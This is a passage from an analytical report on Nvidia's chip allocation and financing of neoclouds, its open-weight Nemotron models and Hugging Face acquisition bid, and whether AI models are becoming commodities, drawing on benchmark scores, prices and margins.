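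While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, paying one customer to buy them mainly changes which customers get chips and adds little to total sales. Nvidia may still expect the support to increase sales later, when supply has caught up with demand and the neoclouds have grown. Its supply commitments give it a reason to plan that far ahead.

### Who buys Nvidia's chips

If Nvidia is steering chips away from hyperscalers, their share of its sales should fall. Nvidia divides its data centre revenue between hyperscale customers and everyone else. NVIDIA (2026) defines hyperscale customers as public clouds and the world's largest consumer internet companies, which would include Meta. The rest are neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses.

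*Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (secwatch.observer, 2026) reports that hyperscale customers spent $60.1 billion and other buyers $47.5 billion in the quarter to October 2026. Spending by the other buyers was 195% higher than a year earlier, which implies about $16.1 billion then. NVIDIA (2025) reported data centre revenue of $51.2 billion for that quarter, so the other buyers' share of data centre revenue rose from 31% to 44%.

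This apparently strong support for the charge depends heavily on which quarters one compares. Jon Peddie Research's growth rates for the quarter to July 2026 allow estimates of the split for three more quarters.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscale, $ billion | Other buyers, $ billion | Other buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 24 | 17 | 41% |
| October 2025 | 35 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2026 | 43 | 32 | 42% |
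| July 2026 | 49 | 40 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60 | 47.5 | 44% |

The other buyers' share rose by only about four percentage points from July to July. The jump from October to October is so large mainly because hyperscalers bought an unusually large share in the autumn of 2025. In the latest quarter, hyperscalers' purchases grew by about 23%, compared with 19% for everyone else.

Buyers other than the hyperscalers have almost tripled their spending in a year, and some could not have kept up with the hyperscalers without Nvidia's help. The July 2026 backstop programme has had little time to affect sales, because its members still have to build their data centres. But the figures don't show a steady shift away from hyperscalers. The other buyers' share could also have risen modestly without Nvidia steering chips to them, if Google and Amazon met more of their needs with their own chips.

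Nvidia's sales alone clearly make ownership of computing power look more widely spread than it is, because they exclude those custom chips. If 44% of Nvidia's roughly 1.4 million GPUs in the latest quarter went to other buyers, those buyers received about 620,000. Including Broadcom's 800,000 TPUs lowers their share to 28% if all the TPUs went to Google, although some went to Anthropic.

### Who rents the neoclouds' chips

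Chips that CoreWeave owns may be running workloads for OpenAI or Microsoft. Nishball and colleagues found that most neoclouds preferred large five-year contracts, mainly with hyperscalers and leading developers, because those contracts made it easy to borrow. UncoverAlpha describes their customers similarly. Dylan Patel says Google pays SpaceX about $11 an hour for each GPU it rents. When Microsoft needed more capacity than it had expected, it rented a lot from neoclouds.

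So Nvidia can sell to more companies without more companies getting to use its chips. Suppose half of the computing power that Nvidia sells to the other buyers ends up with hyperscalers and leading developers. Everyone else would then get to use only 22% of what Nvidia sells, plus whatever they rent from the hyperscalers. If three-quarters ended up with those large companies, the 22% would fall to 11%.

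Hyperscalers could be renting out a substantial amount of computing power, since outside customers use most of Amazon's Nvidia chips and, according to Huang, all of Oracle's. A small company may rent chips from Amazon, while a giant like Meta rents some from CoreWeave. Lists of chip owners can therefore make chip use look more or less concentrated than it is.

Small companies have trouble renting chips. Nishball and colleagues know of only a few neoclouds that still offer one-year contracts, and some of these ask for full payment in advance. Start-ups have to rent fewer GPUs than they need, accept contracts that are too long, or wait. Companies that run other developers' models for customers have particular trouble because they won't commit for more than a year.

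Nvidia designed its backstop with these renters in mind. A neocloud with a guaranteed minimum income no longer needs a five-year contract to get a loan, and it can charge more for short rentals. If neoclouds use the backstop as Nvidia intends, it will spread the use of chips as well as their ownership. But neoclouds can still choose their customers, and Jarc notes that they like large deals with hyperscalers because the announcements lift their share prices.

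Who owns the chips matters even when the same few companies rent them. Tang says AI developers began to prefer neoclouds because hyperscalers were slow and their networks made GPUs perform worse. He estimates that neoclouds accept operating margins of about 20%, compared with 35–40% at hyperscalers. If their costs were equal, a neocloud's prices would be 19–25% lower. A developer that can rent from CoreWeave also depends less on Google or Microsoft, which sell competing AI products.

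Nvidia also benefits, because most neoclouds fill their data centres with its chips and have no custom chip to promote. It would benefit even if every neocloud rented all its computing power to OpenAI. This weakens the argument that Nvidia wants many equal developers, since it can gain independence from hyperscalers without creating any new developers.

The arrangement may not outlast the shortage. Jarc expects hyperscalers to cancel their neocloud contracts first when they have too much capacity, and developers are starting to build their own data centres. Neoclouds would then need smaller customers, who might prefer a hyperscaler's wider range of services. Nvidia could use its backstops to keep the neoclouds in business for a while, but it would be paying for chips that nobody else wanted to use.

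### The records that would settle the dispute

Nvidia's order records would reveal whether Huang described the queue accurately. They would need to show when each customer placed its order, when the data centre was ready, and when the chips arrived. Suppose CoreWeave and Amazon order the same system on the same day and both have buildings ready six months later. If CoreWeave regularly gets its chips in month six and Amazon in month nine, Nvidia is favouring neoclouds. If both wait equally long, Huang was right about orders.

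The records would also have to include forecasts, because Nvidia could promise a neocloud a large share of next year's chips before anyone placed an order, and then follow the queue exactly. Investigators could compare the amount each customer requested with the amount Nvidia agreed to plan for. They could also check who received the chips when a customer's data centre was late, since Nvidia has the most freedom then.

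If the dependence account is right, a neocloud with a contract to serve OpenAI or Anthropic should get its chips sooner than one that serves hospitals or start-ups, even if both ordered on the same day. Simple favouritism towards neoclouds would not explain that difference.

Whether Nvidia's chip allocation and financing spread computing power depends on who uses the chips, which may not appear in Nvidia's order records. Cloud providers would have to report how many chip-hours they sold to hyperscalers, frontier developers and everyone else. The most useful figures would come from Firmus and Sharon AI once their data centres open, because Nvidia's guarantee should allow them to rent to small customers. If they instead sign five-year contracts with the same few large companies, the guarantee will have given Nvidia more buyers but done little for others who need computing power.

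## Nvidia's open models, the Poolside deal and the bid for Hugging Face

Nvidia also trains AI models and lets anyone download them. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. If Nvidia wants models to become cheap and interchangeable, its most direct method is to give them away. Its models have been good enough to compete with closed developers' cheaper products, but there is little sign that they have taken much business from those developers.

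Nvidia announced on 23 November that its board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, twelve days after he resigned. Huang made open models a personal cause, and predictions that Nvidia would be more cautious without him now have little basis.

### Nemotron

Nvidia's main family of language models is Nemotron. It released the first Nemotron 3 models under its own licence, which allows other companies to modify them and use them commercially. It also publishes training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep to themselves. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, counted more than 500 Nvidia models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face and called Nvidia its largest contributor. But 500 models are less than 0.02% of the 3 million there, and the count doesn't measure how many people use them.

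In March 2026, Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 128 billion parameters that The Decoder described as the company's most capable open-weight model to date. On tests run by Artificial Analysis, it scored slightly higher than OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS and about the same as Claude 4.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models. It scored lower than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B, a Chinese model of similar size. Developers have released much stronger models since March, so these scores reflect Nvidia's position at the time. Nvidia had also completed the first and longest stage of training for a model with 550 billion parameters.

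Nemotron 3 Super combines two designs, the transformer and Mamba. A transformer, the usual design for language models, compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so long documents take a lot of memory. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of fixed size. Combining the two reduces the hardware needed to process long documents. Nvidia sells that hardware, but it would probably gain little by making its models less efficient, because customers could get efficient models from Chinese developers anyway.

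In the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of companies that develop open models with it. The founding members included Mistral, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines Lab, Perplexity and Cursor. None of them has as much computing power as OpenAI or Anthropic. A shared base model would spare each of them the cost of training one alone, but it could also make their products more alike, because they would all start from the same parameters.

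### What the $26 billion pays for

The Decoder reported in March that Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models. It cited a securities filing and interviews in which Nvidia executives confirmed the plan to Wired.

The filing supports a weaker claim. *Nvidia Commits $26 Billion in Cloud Compute to Build Open-Weight AI Models* traces the $26 billion to contracts under which Nvidia rents computing power from cloud companies. Nvidia told investors that the contracts would support its "research and development efforts and DGX Cloud offerings". DGX Cloud is Nvidia's own service for renting out computing power. Three months earlier, these commitments totaled $12.6 billion.

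By late April they had reached $30 billion, according to Nvidia's next quarterly filing. Nvidia again gave research and development as the main purpose, without mentioning open models, and noted that the capacity could be reduced or terminated. Nvidia's researchers also design chips and write software for robots and cars, so they will need some of this computing power for that work. But Nvidia can also train models in data centres it leases, and it expected to begin leases worth another $32.4 billion, mainly for research. The $26 billion is therefore a poor measure of its budget for open models, which could be larger or smaller.

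Even if Nvidia spent all of it on open models, that would be $1.3 billion a quarter. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, perhaps $4.8 billion of it on training and research. Nvidia would be spending about one-fourth of that, which could pay for good models, but probably not for one that stayed ahead of Anthropic's best.

Nvidia can easily afford the plan, which would cost $5.2 billion a year, or about 1% of revenue at the latest quarter's rate. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia would recover the cost if its open models led to $7 billion a year in additional chip sales, an increase of 1.5%. OpenAI and Anthropic could not justify a free model this way, because neither earns a margin on the chips other people use to run it.

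Some reports suggest that Nvidia has spent much more. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that Nvidia had already invested "tens of billions of dollars" in its own open-source models. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show company-wide operating expenses of $7.6 billion in the quarter to April.

### Buying developers' staff and technology

Nvidia can also get better models by hiring the people who build them. In August 2026, it licensed technology and hired staff from Poolside, a start-up that trains models to write software, in a $6 billion deal. Coding is one of the main things businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic for, so a strong free coding model would compete with an important part of their business.

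The Poolside deal resembles Nvidia's earlier one with Groq. The US Justice Department was reportedly examining whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). The same question applies to Poolside. A company that buys another outright must usually notify officials and wait, but a licence combined with job offers may not require this.

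Stan also reported that Nvidia was in talks with Reflection AI, an open-model developer it already backs, about a takeover or a larger investment. If Nvidia absorbs its smaller partners, fewer independent developers will remain, which weakens the claim that it wants many of them. Such deals might still make models cheaper. If the former Poolside team produced a free model as good as the ones businesses now pay for, dozens of companies could host it and compete on price.

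Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in laboratories developing advanced models (Fortune, 2026). That is almost twice what Nvidia plans to spend on open models over five years. Much of it went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so Nvidia owns shares in companies that the free models it funds might hurt.

### What Hugging Face does

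Hugging Face hosts AI models much as GitHub hosts program code. A developer uploads a model's parameters with a page describing it, and others can download the model, adapt it and upload their version. Hugging Face also maintains Transformers, a free software library that many programmers use to load and run models, and it sells hosting to customers who don't want to run models themselves. According to Huang's announcement, more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site.

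Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, with about $11.9 billion going to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay. TechSpot's *Nvidia closes in on $12.9 billion Hugging Face acquisition* (2026) cites an estimate that Hugging Face's annualized revenue was $150 million, which makes the price about 86 times revenue. Less than a year earlier, Hugging Face had reportedly rejected a $500 million investment from Nvidia that valued it at $7 billion. Huang wrote that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached him this time.

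Nvidia's competitors Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm invested alongside it in 2023, when Hugging Face was worth $4.5 billion. Any that kept their shares will make a good profit by selling to Nvidia, but they will then depend on a site that a competitor owns.

Fortune's August article gives a reason for the purchase. Closed developers increasingly run their models on custom chips, while people who download an open-weight model have to find their own hardware, usually Nvidia's. The more business goes to open models, the less Nvidia has to worry about Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium.

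If owning Hugging Face increased Nvidia's sales by just 1%, it would add about $3.5 billion a year in gross profit, enough to recover the purchase price in under four years. Like Nvidia's backstops for neoclouds, the purchase makes most sense as preparation for a time when chips are easier to get.

Nvidia would also gain information. In w.media's *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face*, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya says the deal would give Nvidia "control of the town square" and an early view of where AI is going, which could influence its chip designs. If AMD wants the Transformers library to support an unreleased chip, its engineers may also have to share details of that chip with a company Nvidia owns.

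### What Nvidia promised

Huang promised that Hugging Face would stay open to every model builder, continue to support competing clouds and chips, and not require developers to use Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy models through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks these commitments, notes that Nvidia put all but the last in a securities filing. The hardware promise appeared only in Huang's statements, although one of these is on Nvidia's corporate blog.

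Nvidia could keep all four promises and still use the site to favour its own chips. The table gives examples of what each promise would allow, though Nvidia has not announced any of these changes.

| Promise | Where Nvidia made it | What Nvidia could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The site stays open to the whole industry | Securities filing | Show models tuned for its chips first in search results |
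| Users upload and download what they choose | Securities filing | Host some models at lower prices than others |
| Other chip makers stay supported | Securities filing | Make new models work on its own chips months before anyone else's |
| Nvidia hardware is not required | Huang's announcement | Send requests to Nvidia-based hosts unless the user chooses another |

The last example concerns routing. Customers can use a model through Hugging Face without running it themselves, and another company's servers may produce the answer. If customers send a million requests a day and 70% of those requests go to the site's default host, whoever sets that default decides where 700,000 requests go, even though customers can choose another host.

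EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) describes the plan as an independent, "compute-agnostic" platform that would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware, which is broader than Huang's written promises. If Nvidia committed to this, it could not make most of the changes in the table. Inside the Suits sensibly suggests checking, a year after the purchase, whether people can upload, download and run a model built for AMD's or Intel's chips on equal terms.

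Users could also leave. Anyone can copy an open-weight model to another website, so Nvidia could not hide a popular model for long. The discussions, the links from other software and the habits of 18 million people would be harder to move, though. Nvidia could probably influence small choices, such as which host a user tries first, but it would have trouble keeping a competitor's model or chip off the market.

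### The Justice Department's questions

On 28 October 2026 Reuters reported that Justice Department officials were asking how the purchase would affect competition. According to Stan's summary of the report, they wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt competitors. The department declined to comment on the review, but said it would continue to prioritise advancing "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI.

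The review is part of the broader investigation into Nvidia's conduct. 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials were also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If Nvidia has used scarce GPUs to sell other products, officials have more reason to worry about what it would do with Hugging Face.

They are also looking at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. Some AI specialists feared that Nvidia would restrict access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open. The purchase could provide early evidence of how Nvidia treats an open product that its competitors' customers also need.

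Nvidia has made a similar promise before. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of its competitors use, and said it would keep licensing those designs to everyone. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to stop the purchase, and Nvidia abandoned it in 2022. The Hugging Face deal is easier to defend because competitors could copy the models hosted there in days, whereas replacing Arm's designs would have taken them years.

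The review had not gone far by late October. 方 (2026), in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, reported that officials had not publicly challenged the deal or publicly issued a "second request", a demand for detailed documents that delays a merger while the companies answer it. On 4 December EconoTimes reported that the companies still needed approval and aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. Officials could approve it on condition that Nvidia keeps its public promises, which a court could then enforce.

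### The open letter

In July 2026, soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Nvidia and Microsoft led a public appeal for open-weight models, which Huang helped write. According to Nvidia, it was titled "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" and more than 200 companies and organisations signed it. Hugging Face was among them, and agreed to be bought by Nvidia less than two months later.

Fortune (2026) quoted the letter's main claim, that America's leadership would depend on "a strong, open ecosystem that diffuses into every sector" rather than on a single frontier model. The letter presented open weights as a way for the United States to compete, and did not mention China or Moonshot. That argument is easier to make to American politicians than a defence of Kimi K3.

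The main objection is that Nvidia wants openness in AI models, where other companies make the money. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, competitors can sell the same model. Nvidia has not opened its chip designs or the core of CUDA in the same way, and doing so would help AMD far more than a free Nemotron model helps anyone compete with Nvidia. Microsoft is in a similar position because it can rent out servers to run whichever model a customer prefers.

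The objection is weaker against the letter's actual request. According to TechSpot, the signatories urged policymakers to keep advanced model weights accessible. They did not ask the government to make OpenAI or Anthropic publish theirs. A company can reasonably defend other people's right to give a product away while selling its own. But Nvidia's argument that openness spreads the benefits of AI also applies to chips, and Huang has not explained why it should apply only to models.

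Nvidia's deal to buy Hugging Face soon gave it another reason to care about the policy, because the website would lose value if Washington banned some of its most popular models. When Nvidia announced the purchase, it warned investors that governments might restrict open-source AI and models that originated in China, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*.

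### Why Nvidia gives models away

Nvidia told investors in its annual report that it had sped up its releases of open models "in support of market development". This supports the simplest explanation, that Nvidia gives models away to sell more chips. The statement is better evidence than a speech about sharing the benefits of AI, because companies can face legal action for misleading investors.

Chip sales in general do not explain why Nvidia needs its own models, though. Customers could already download Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models for free, and in March at least one of these was better than Nemotron 3 Super at a similar size. If Nvidia only wanted to increase the use of AI, it could have promoted those models and saved the cost of training.

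Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, gave Wired a different reason, saying that Nvidia built large models "to stretch our systems" and plan future hardware. A training run keeps thousands of chips, storage devices and network links busy for weeks, so it can reveal faults that a short test would miss. This is a believable reason to train models even if nobody outside Nvidia used them, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia publishes them or wants to own Hugging Face.

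The Decoder puts more weight on keeping developers on Nvidia's hardware. A company training a model chooses number formats and layer sizes that suit a particular chip, and writes low-level programs to make the model run quickly on it. Suppose AMD sells a chip for 70% of the price of Nvidia's. If a model runs at 80% of the speed on AMD's chip, AMD offers 14% more performance per dollar. If the model is tuned for Nvidia and runs at only 60% of the speed on AMD's, AMD offers 14% less, so tuning could decide which chip a customer buys.

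In its filing for the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia warned that open-source AI could reduce demand for its products if people ran it on competitors' platforms. Sun Microsystems made the mistake of weakening demand for its own hardware this way with Java. A supply of good models that run best on CUDA would be one way for Nvidia to avoid doing the same.

Published tests could show how much the tuning matters. If Nemotron lost much more speed than Qwen when moved from Nvidia's GPUs to AMD's, Nvidia's models would be helping to keep customers on its chips. If both lost about the same, this explanation would be weaker, although Nvidia might still benefit from being the first company to support its own models well.

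Competition with Huawei is a version of the same motive. The Decoder mentioned reports that DeepSeek had trained a new model entirely on Huawei's chips, and conflicting reports that it was still using Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. An earlier attempt to train on Huawei's chips had reportedly failed because of unstable performance and immature software. If a leading free model ran best on Huawei's hardware, Nvidia would want to offer customers an alternative. Western companies that avoid Chinese models for security reasons might also want one.

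But Nvidia does not seem to object to Chinese models as such. Huang defended Kimi K3 in public, and Nvidia treated Chinese models as an asset to Hugging Face when it warned about restrictions. This suggests that Nvidia cares more about which chips a model runs on than about who made it. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will have to decide how prominently to show models that help Huawei sell chips.

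None of this establishes that Nvidia wants to reduce the leading developers' profits. A free model on a level with Claude 4.5 Haiku threatens sales of their cheaper models but not their expensive ones, so Nvidia could offer one and still hope that its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic rise. The bid for Hugging Face is stronger evidence for the complement argument, because Hugging Face distributes every open-weight model, including those closest to the frontier. If Nvidia depended on a few developers' profits, it would have less reason to pay $12.93 billion to help their free competitors reach more customers.

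### Whether closed developers have lost customers

In March 2026 The Decoder wrote that Western industry had not broadly adopted Chinese open models and was moving towards closed ones from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Some companies, including Cursor, have since chosen open models. Although Cursor is a member of Nvidia's coalition, it built its coding model on one of Moonshot's instead of Nemotron.

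Popularity on Hugging Face supports the same conclusion. EconoTimes reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B became the site's most-liked model in September, after more than 13,000 people liked it in its first month. Likes are weak evidence of lost sales because they come from people who enjoy trying new models, many of whom were never going to pay for Claude. Downloads are not much better evidence, since one person may download a model and never run it, while a hosting company may download it once and serve a million customers.

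Revenue figures also suggest that closed developers have little cause for alarm. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Hugging Face, at its reported rate, would take in less than $40 million in a quarter. Most spending on open models goes to other companies, such as cloud providers and chip makers, so the gap between spending on closed and open models is smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, Anthropic could not have earned that much if free models had already replaced most of what it sells.

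Nemotron could still affect closed developers without taking many of their customers. A business that has tested a free model can use it to bargain for a lower price from Anthropic, and download counts would not show this. A company that already runs open models for simple tasks can also switch more easily, because its engineers know how to host them. To measure Nvidia's contribution, researchers would need to ask businesses that use Nemotron which model they would have used without it. Only those that would have paid for Claude or GPT, rather than chosen Qwen, represent lost sales for Anthropic and OpenAI.

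## Whether models are becoming commodities

Closed developers have kept most of their customers, but what they sell could still be close to a commodity. A commodity market has close substitutes, customers who can switch easily, prices near the cost of running the model, and thin profits for developers. By late 2026 the market for AI models had split in two. Below the frontier, about a dozen developers offered similar open-weight models at prices that roughly followed running costs. At the frontier, customers still paid Anthropic much more than its answers cost to produce, although its lead over the best open-weight model was only a few months.

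### How close the substitutes are

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the score each. In November 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 (Artificial Analysis' *오픈 웨이트 모델 비교*), while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 (Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*). Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 65 and led Kimi by 19 points. The second-best open-weight model, Tencent's Hy4, scored only 35.

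A month earlier, Kimi K3.1 Pro had led GPT-6 Astra by 55 points to 53, as 송 (2026) reported on the Korean news site Wikitree. Artificial Analysis then changed the tests in its index, and Kimi trailed by 11 points. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the gap between the best closed and open models in April at 6 points, but that was also on older tests, so the scores do not form a single trend.

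Results depend on the tests partly because developers train for the ones they can see. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that a developer can easily build practice tasks that closely resemble a public test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers haven't seen a business's own tasks either, so a business should probably expect open models to be closer to 8–10 months behind on them.

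Other estimates of the lag range from three to seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026, and compared the difference in ability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models are further behind in some specialised skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

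Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. The time roughly halved with each era, from about 17 months for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.5 months for OpenAI's o1 and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5.

But the leading closed developers also sped up, releasing a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Open models were about 2.4 releases behind in the first era, 2.2 in the second and 2.9 in the third. An open model now matches a given closed model much sooner, but by then the closed developers have still released two or three more.

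Closed models are better substitutes for each other. On Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers, four American companies were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Anthropic led OpenAI, in fourth place, by 22 points, which means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time. Its lead over DeepSeek was 79 points, which raises that to about 61%. Leads are also brief. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no model since then had led for much more than three months.

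### What a given level of ability costs

Open-weight models look most like commodities in their prices. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)* compares large open-weight models on another scale, the Progress Index. The table shows seven of the top twelve in early December. Prices are per million tokens, of which 70% are input the model has already processed and stored, 20% are new input and 10% are output. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, so they roughly indicate how much computing an answer takes.

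| Model | Progress Index | Active parameters, billion | Price per million tokens | Cents per billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | 104 | $1.54 | 1.5 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 326 | 50 | $0.45 | 0.9 |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | 55 | $0.52 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 321 | 16 | $0.18 | 1.1 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 318 | 42 | $0.18 | 0.4 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 317 | 23 | $0.10 | 0.4 |
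| Alibaba Qwen3.8 2.4T | 316 | 95 | $1.18 | 1.2 |

The most expensive model costs 15 times as much per token as the cheapest, but only about 3.5 times as much per active parameter. Much of the price difference therefore follows the amount of computing. This is a rough test, because memory use also affects the cost and some developers may be selling at a loss.

About 30 companies sell access to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 22 sell access to Kimi K3.1 Pro. A customer who dislikes one host's price can get the same model from another. But a developer can publish a model's parameters and still face little competition in selling it. Artificial Analysis lists only Tencent as a host for Hy4 and only Amazon for Ergo. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 restricts some commercial use, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*, but 11 companies host it.

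Moonshot also raised its prices as it approached the frontier. At launch, it charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, compared with $4 for Kimi K2.6 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Customers seem willing to pay extra for a model near the frontier whether or not its parameters are public.

At the frontier, a given level of ability quickly gets cheaper, while the newest model stays expensive. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that on 17 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task to run on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored within one point of it for $1.04, so a customer satisfied with about that level of ability could pay 62% less. Kimi K3 scored within three points of Fable 5 for $0.94. A week later Anthropic released Opus 5, which matched Fable 5 for 26% less, according to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026).

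Customers who wanted the best model got no such discount. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, had the highest score Artificial Analysis (2026) had yet measured, and cost 20% more per task than Fable 5. OpenAI then charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. By then GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20, the same as Anthropic charges for Opus 5.5. One would expect identical prices if the two companies were competing closely on models just below the best.

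List prices can exaggerate how much a customer saves by choosing an open model. GPT-6 Astra costs $7.70 per million tokens on the mix used in the table, five times as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but customers can choose how much effort it puts into a task. At the lowest setting, it scored 43 on the Intelligence Index, three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, and produced less than a fifth as many output tokens as at the highest. The highest setting cost $6.24 per task, so the lowest would cost about $1.20 if cost fell in proportion to output. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task on October's version of the index, which used different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Still, a customer who needs only Kimi K3.1 Pro's level of ability might save little by leaving OpenAI.

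Small differences in ability can also justify large differences in price. In July, Fable 5 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of business strategy and operations tests but cost over 100 times as much, at $3.48 per task compared with $0.03 (The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*). If those 12 points meant 12 more successes in every 100 tasks, Fable 5 would cost an extra $345 per 100 tasks, or about $29 for each additional success. That would be worth paying if a company would otherwise pay a lawyer to redo the failed work, but not if it were sorting photos.

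### Whether customers switch

A customer who uses a model over the internet can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code. Amazon's Bedrock makes this even easier by offering many developers' models under one bill and one set of security rules. *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) estimated in May that at least 80–90% of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. Some probably used cheaper models as well, but most customers stayed with Anthropic even though they could easily leave.

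Open models have improved since then. Cloutier and colleagues reported in August that Fireworks, which hosts them, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI sold to programmers at the end of March. OpenAI's volume may well have grown between March and August, which would make the gap smaller. Tokens are also a poor guide to revenue. At DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's price of $0.18 per million, 40 trillion tokens would bring in about $7 million a day, while Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter.

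In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they found that both start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs consider the models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they had some reason to emphasise how far the models had spread. Their examples show that well-known companies will use an open model, but not how much work those companies have taken away from OpenAI or Anthropic.

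The chairs also warned that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, an open model is much easier to adopt than to leave. A company can try one in an afternoon, but once it has trained the model further on its own data and built products around it, it would have to redo a lot of work to switch. Customers of a true commodity can change suppliers without redoing work.

Closed developers also give customers reasons to stay that have little to do with a model's scores. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They said this was because tests are an imperfect guide to real work and because Anthropic had built better products around its model, such as its coding tool Claude Code. Nishball and colleagues noted that Anthropic had blocked some other companies' tools from working with Claude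 Code subscriptions. A customer who likes Claude Code would therefore lose a familiar tool as well as a model by leaving.

### Who keeps the money

Anthropic's gross margin on inference has moved in the opposite direction from what one would expect in a commodity market. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that it was −94% in 2024, 38% in 2025 and in the mid-60s in early 2026. So Anthropic spent $1.94 to earn each dollar in 2024, and about 35 cents two years later. (Nishball and colleagues, who work for the same firm, had put the margin above 70% a few weeks earlier, so these estimates are uncertain by several points.)

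The margin rose even though Anthropic cut its prices. In November 2025 it charged a third as much for Opus 4.5 as it had for earlier Opus models. Nishball and colleagues explain that the cost of producing tokens fell faster than prices. In one of their tests, better software alone made the same GPU produce 14 times as many tokens. A recent Nvidia system produced 17 to 32 times as many tokens per GPU as the older H100 and cost only about 70% more to own and run, so each token would cost 5–10% as much. Falling prices are therefore a sign of commoditisation only if prices fall faster than the cost of producing tokens.

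Customers also pay much less than the list price suggests. Opus 4.7 was listed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, but Nishball and colleagues found that they paid an average of about $0.99 per million tokens. A model working as an agent repeatedly reads the same files and instructions. The group sent about 300 input tokens for each output token, and over 90% of the input was stored text, for which Anthropic charged only $0.50 per million tokens. Anthropic apparently still earned a high margin at the average price of $0.99.

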